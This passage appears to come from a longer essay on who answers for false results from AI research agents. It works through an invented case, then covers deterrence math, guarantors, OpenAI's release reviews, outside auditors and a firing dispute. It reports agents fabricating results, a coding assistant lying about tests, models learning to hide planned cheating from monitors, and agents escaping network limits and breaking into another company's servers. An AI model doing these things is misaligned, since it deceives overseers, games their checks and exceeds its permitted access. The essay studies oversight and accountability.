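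Suppose agents produce 100 false results and the monitor catches half, so 50 reach a reviewer. With four hours for each write-up, the reviewer catches 70% of these and 15 get through. With 20 minutes, the reviewer catches 20% and 40 get through. The extra 25 errors come from the schedule Victor set. By Thompson's test, Victor contributed more than Hana did, and he can't easily plead ignorance or compulsion.

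In practice, Hana is more likely to get the blame. Her name is on the form, and it is easy to show that she didn't open the logs. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people who had little control over an automated system take the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators who had misread the situation.

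Accident investigators use the substitution test for this. They ask whether another competent person in the same conditions would probably have made the same mistake. If a reviewer with 20 minutes misses 80% of false results, another reviewer in Hana's place would probably have made the same mistake, so replacing her would achieve little.

That doesn't excuse her completely, because she marked the result as verified when she had only read about it. She could have written "read, logs not checked" in a few seconds, and Victor would then have known how little her approval meant. If the company's form offered only "verified" and "rejected", whoever designed it is also partly to blame.

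### Whether anyone committed misconduct

Under the US rule on misconduct in health research, a finding of misconduct requires that the conduct was intentional, knowing or reckless and that it departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community. The evidence must also make misconduct more likely than not.

An agent can't commit misconduct under this rule, because an allegation has to be against someone and an agent is neither a person nor a legal entity. Any allegation would have to be against the people who ran, reviewed and reported the work. None of them meant to publish a false result, so the question is whether they were reckless. The current text defines recklessness as proposing, performing or reviewing research, or reporting its results, with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

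The definition requires that the person knew of the risk and was indifferent to it. A specialist can hardly claim in late 2026 not to know that research agents sometimes report work they didn't do. Whether the person was indifferent depends on what they did next. Tom would be reckless if he saw the crash alert and passed on the write-up without looking at it. If he realised that the result couldn't exist and passed on the write-up anyway, he acted knowingly. Hana is a borderline case because time pressure explains why she didn't open the logs, but not why she reported a check she hadn't made.

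On a reasonable reading, someone who relies on unchecked output is reckless if they know that agents often make this kind of error, could check with little effort, and present the result without disclosing that nobody checked it. Finding the log of one training run takes minutes, so the second condition is often easy to meet. Someone who checks properly and still repeats an agent's error has made an honest error, which the rule excludes.

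The rule fits this case badly in two ways. It doesn't clearly cover Victor, who didn't propose, perform or review the research, although he might count as reporting it if he put the result in a safety report. The field also has no settled practice for checking agents. If most laboratories don't read the logs, a reviewer who doesn't read them hasn't departed from accepted practice, even if that practice is risky. Professional bodies could fix this second problem by publishing a minimum standard, such as tracing every result that supports a release.

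A company that pays for its own alignment research may not be subject to this rule or to other federal agencies' similar policies for research they fund.

### Deterrence

Punishment can also discourage the next person from cutting corners. In the standard economic model, a penalty deters someone if

p × L > g

where p is the chance of detection, L is the loss from the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a reviewer skips a four-hour check and so saves time worth $600, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. The laboratory later rechecks 120 of 1,601 outputs at random, or about 7.5%.

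If the laboratory punishes reviewers only for faults they missed, a reviewer who skips a check is rarely caught. With 7.5% of outputs rechecked, a fault rate of 2.4%, and rechecks that notice half the faults, the chance of detection is 0.075 × 0.024 × 0.5, or 0.09%, and the penalty would have to exceed about $667,000 to deter skipping. If the laboratory instead punishes reviewers for claiming a check they didn't make, whether or not the result was wrong, the chance of detection is 7.5% and the penalty only has to exceed $8,000. Rechecking half the outputs would reduce that to $1,200. A laboratory should therefore audit whether the checks took place, and record which files each reviewer opened. This is also fairer, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the reviewer happened to receive a faulty write-up.

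None of this works on a reviewer who had no time to do the check. A heavier penalty would only make Hana more anxious or quicker to reject everything.

The threat of punishment doesn't work on the agent either, because a model has no career to lose, and if the company stops using it, the company bears the loss. Developers can make false reports less likely by penalising them during training, but they can penalise only the ones they detect, and the penalties can teach a model to hide them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that when they penalised a model for stating in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, it learned to conceal the plan and often cheated anyway. A laboratory should keep some of its checks out of training, so that it can still tell whether fabrication has become rarer or only harder to detect.

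The penalties that matter most therefore have to reach operators and companies, which decide how much checking to pay for. These penalties may need to be very large. If releasing a month early is worth $50 million and there is a 5% chance that anyone will trace a resulting harm back to the faulty research, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter the early release. Fines and lawsuits can deal with smaller harms, such as a shop's lost orders. For a catastrophe, even the largest penalty may not be enough, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns, so the worst harms need checks before release.

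### One guarantor, several functions or the whole company

One way to assign responsibility is to name a guarantor, a person who answers for the integrity of a whole piece of work. *When Authorship Fails* (Rennie, Yank and Emanuel, 1997) proposed this for medical papers, because those with long author lists often had nobody who would answer for the whole paper. With a guarantor, the shop or a regulator would know whom to ask. But guarantors can answer only for work they are able to check. Nobody could honestly guarantee 1,601 write-ups that would take three years to review, and a company that appointed someone to do it would be creating a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for errors they could not have caught. It is more realistic to name a guarantor for each safety claim behind a release. In the invented case, the claim would be that the method works on the larger model, which one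 person could check in a day.

A team can also divide responsibility by function, so that Nadia answers for the metric, Tom for the run, Hana for the check and Victor for the release. This matches blame to control much better and tells people their duties in advance, but it can miss errors that fall between functions. Nadia's monitor searched for copied test data, Hana assumed it had also compared the results with the logs, and neither thought the comparison was her job. Someone therefore needs to look for such errors, which is a good role for the guarantor.

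The third way is to hold the institution liable. If the company has to compensate the shop whether or not anyone was careless, the shop doesn't need to work out which of four employees was at fault. The cost also falls on the organisation that set the deadline. This is the best answer when everyone took reasonable care. But the shop would still have to show that the assistant's false claim caused its loss, and the company may have limited its liability in the contract. Employees may also take less care if only the company pays.

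Existing AI law may not help with a loss of this size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act, but those risks are catastrophic or systemic. Two days of lost orders would fall under ordinary contract and negligence law.

These three ways of assigning responsibility work best together. The company should pay for the harm, the people who perform each function should answer for their part of the work, and a guarantor should answer for each claim that the release depends on. Authorship is a poor substitute for any of them because it makes people accountable for a paper, and the company may never publish the result.

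### What each person needs

It is unfair to hold people responsible for a task they had no real chance of doing well. Each of the four needs enough time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse.

| Person | Answers for | Time | Access | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Whether the benchmark and monitor look for the right things | A few days to try them on planted errors before the run | Faults found in earlier runs | To withdraw a benchmark that agents have gamed |
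| Tom | The agents' instructions and records | Enough to look into every crashed run behind a reported result | Full logs and settings | To stop a run or send a write-up back |
| Hana | Whether the results match the evidence | About four hours for each write-up | Logs, code and a processor for reruns | To mark a result as unchecked and block its use in a release |
| Victor | Whether the evidence is good enough for a release | Enough to question the other three | A list of the results behind each safety claim, with unchecked ones marked | To delay the release without losing pay or position |

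Time is the easiest of these to provide. Reviewing Hana's 12 write-ups properly would take 48 hours and cost $7,200, which is very little compared with the value of a release. Only the write-ups that support the release need the full four hours each.

The power to refuse is harder to provide. If Victor sets Hana's deadlines and decides whether she gets promoted, she may hesitate to block his release even if the rules allow it. She should report to someone whose success doesn't depend on the release date. Her refusal should also be recorded, so that if Victor overrules her, he has to give a reason and answer for the decision himself.

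### How OpenAI approves its models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how one large laboratory divides these responsibilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs before deployment. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026.

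In November 2026, OpenAI described its newer practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which is summarised in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model moves through three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. Before each move, a safety review must assess the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage, and the board committee oversees them.

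In the invented case, a review like this would give the company another chance to catch the false result before release. Catching it would depend on whether the reviewers saw the logs or only Hana's mark. The structure also makes it fairly clear who answers for the release, though "leadership" is a group. It is less clear who would answer for one false result among the many that support the decision.

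OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about how risky a system is. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they may be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. A safety case could help with the problem of many hands, because it lists the claims behind a decision and each claim could have a named guarantor.

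An incident at OpenAI shows why the power to stop work matters. On September 20, an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A long delay is now more likely to come from deciding whether to give the order, so the person who receives the alert should have the authority to give it.

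OpenAI investigates safeguard failures even when they cause no harm. Any employee can propose making an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. Hana could use this process to raise the false result afterward, but the company would still decide whether to make it public.

### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can check a company's work without depending on its managers for promotion. On September 29, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump that includes independent audits, and in December they agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company has until December 31, 2026, to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor, both of which will monitor its models. Each company must also announce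 by then how it will introduce internal controls, including ones to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date.

The deadlines improve on the original accord, which had none, but they apply only to hiring auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's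 AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, there is no penalty for missing a deadline. So L in the deterrence model above is zero, apart from any damage to a company's reputation or its relations with the government.

An auditor who monitors model safety also won't necessarily look at the research behind a safety claim. In the invented case, an auditor who read only the company's safety report would have repeated the agent's error, while one who tested the coding assistant directly might have caught it lying about test results.

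Companies that hire their own auditors create a conflict of interest, because a strict auditor may lose the contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this problem among industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

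Alignment is much harder to measure than pollution, so repeating an AI auditor's work would be harder than repeating a pollution auditor's. But auditors in either field can be randomly assigned and centrally paid. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let an independent body choose the auditors. Legislation could also set standards for the auditors. OpenAI has announced its support for two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

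OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on the company's premises, which could give them the access that an auditor of research needs. Protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes, discussions with employees and publication. The assessors' independence will depend on who settles disputes and whether OpenAI can delay or block a critical report.

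### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside assessors also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. That was part of a dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI said it dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further detail.

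The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. All three feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

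Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, because neither side has published the messages. Both could be partly right, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying to make a model safer. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as details that would help an attacker. An independent person with access to the messages and the policy could examine whether the researchers broke a clear rule and whether the company enforced it equally in other cases.

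The dispute still matters to employees who weren't involved. Suppose Hana discovers the false result after the release, and Victor tells her to leave it alone. She could go to an outside assessor if one is working in the building. But if she isn't sure what she may share, and has seen colleagues lose their jobs after a disagreement about that, she may say nothing. The company could reduce that risk by telling staff in writing which records they may always show an assessor, including the logs behind any result used in a release. It could also have someone outside the management chain review any dismissal that involves contact with an assessor.
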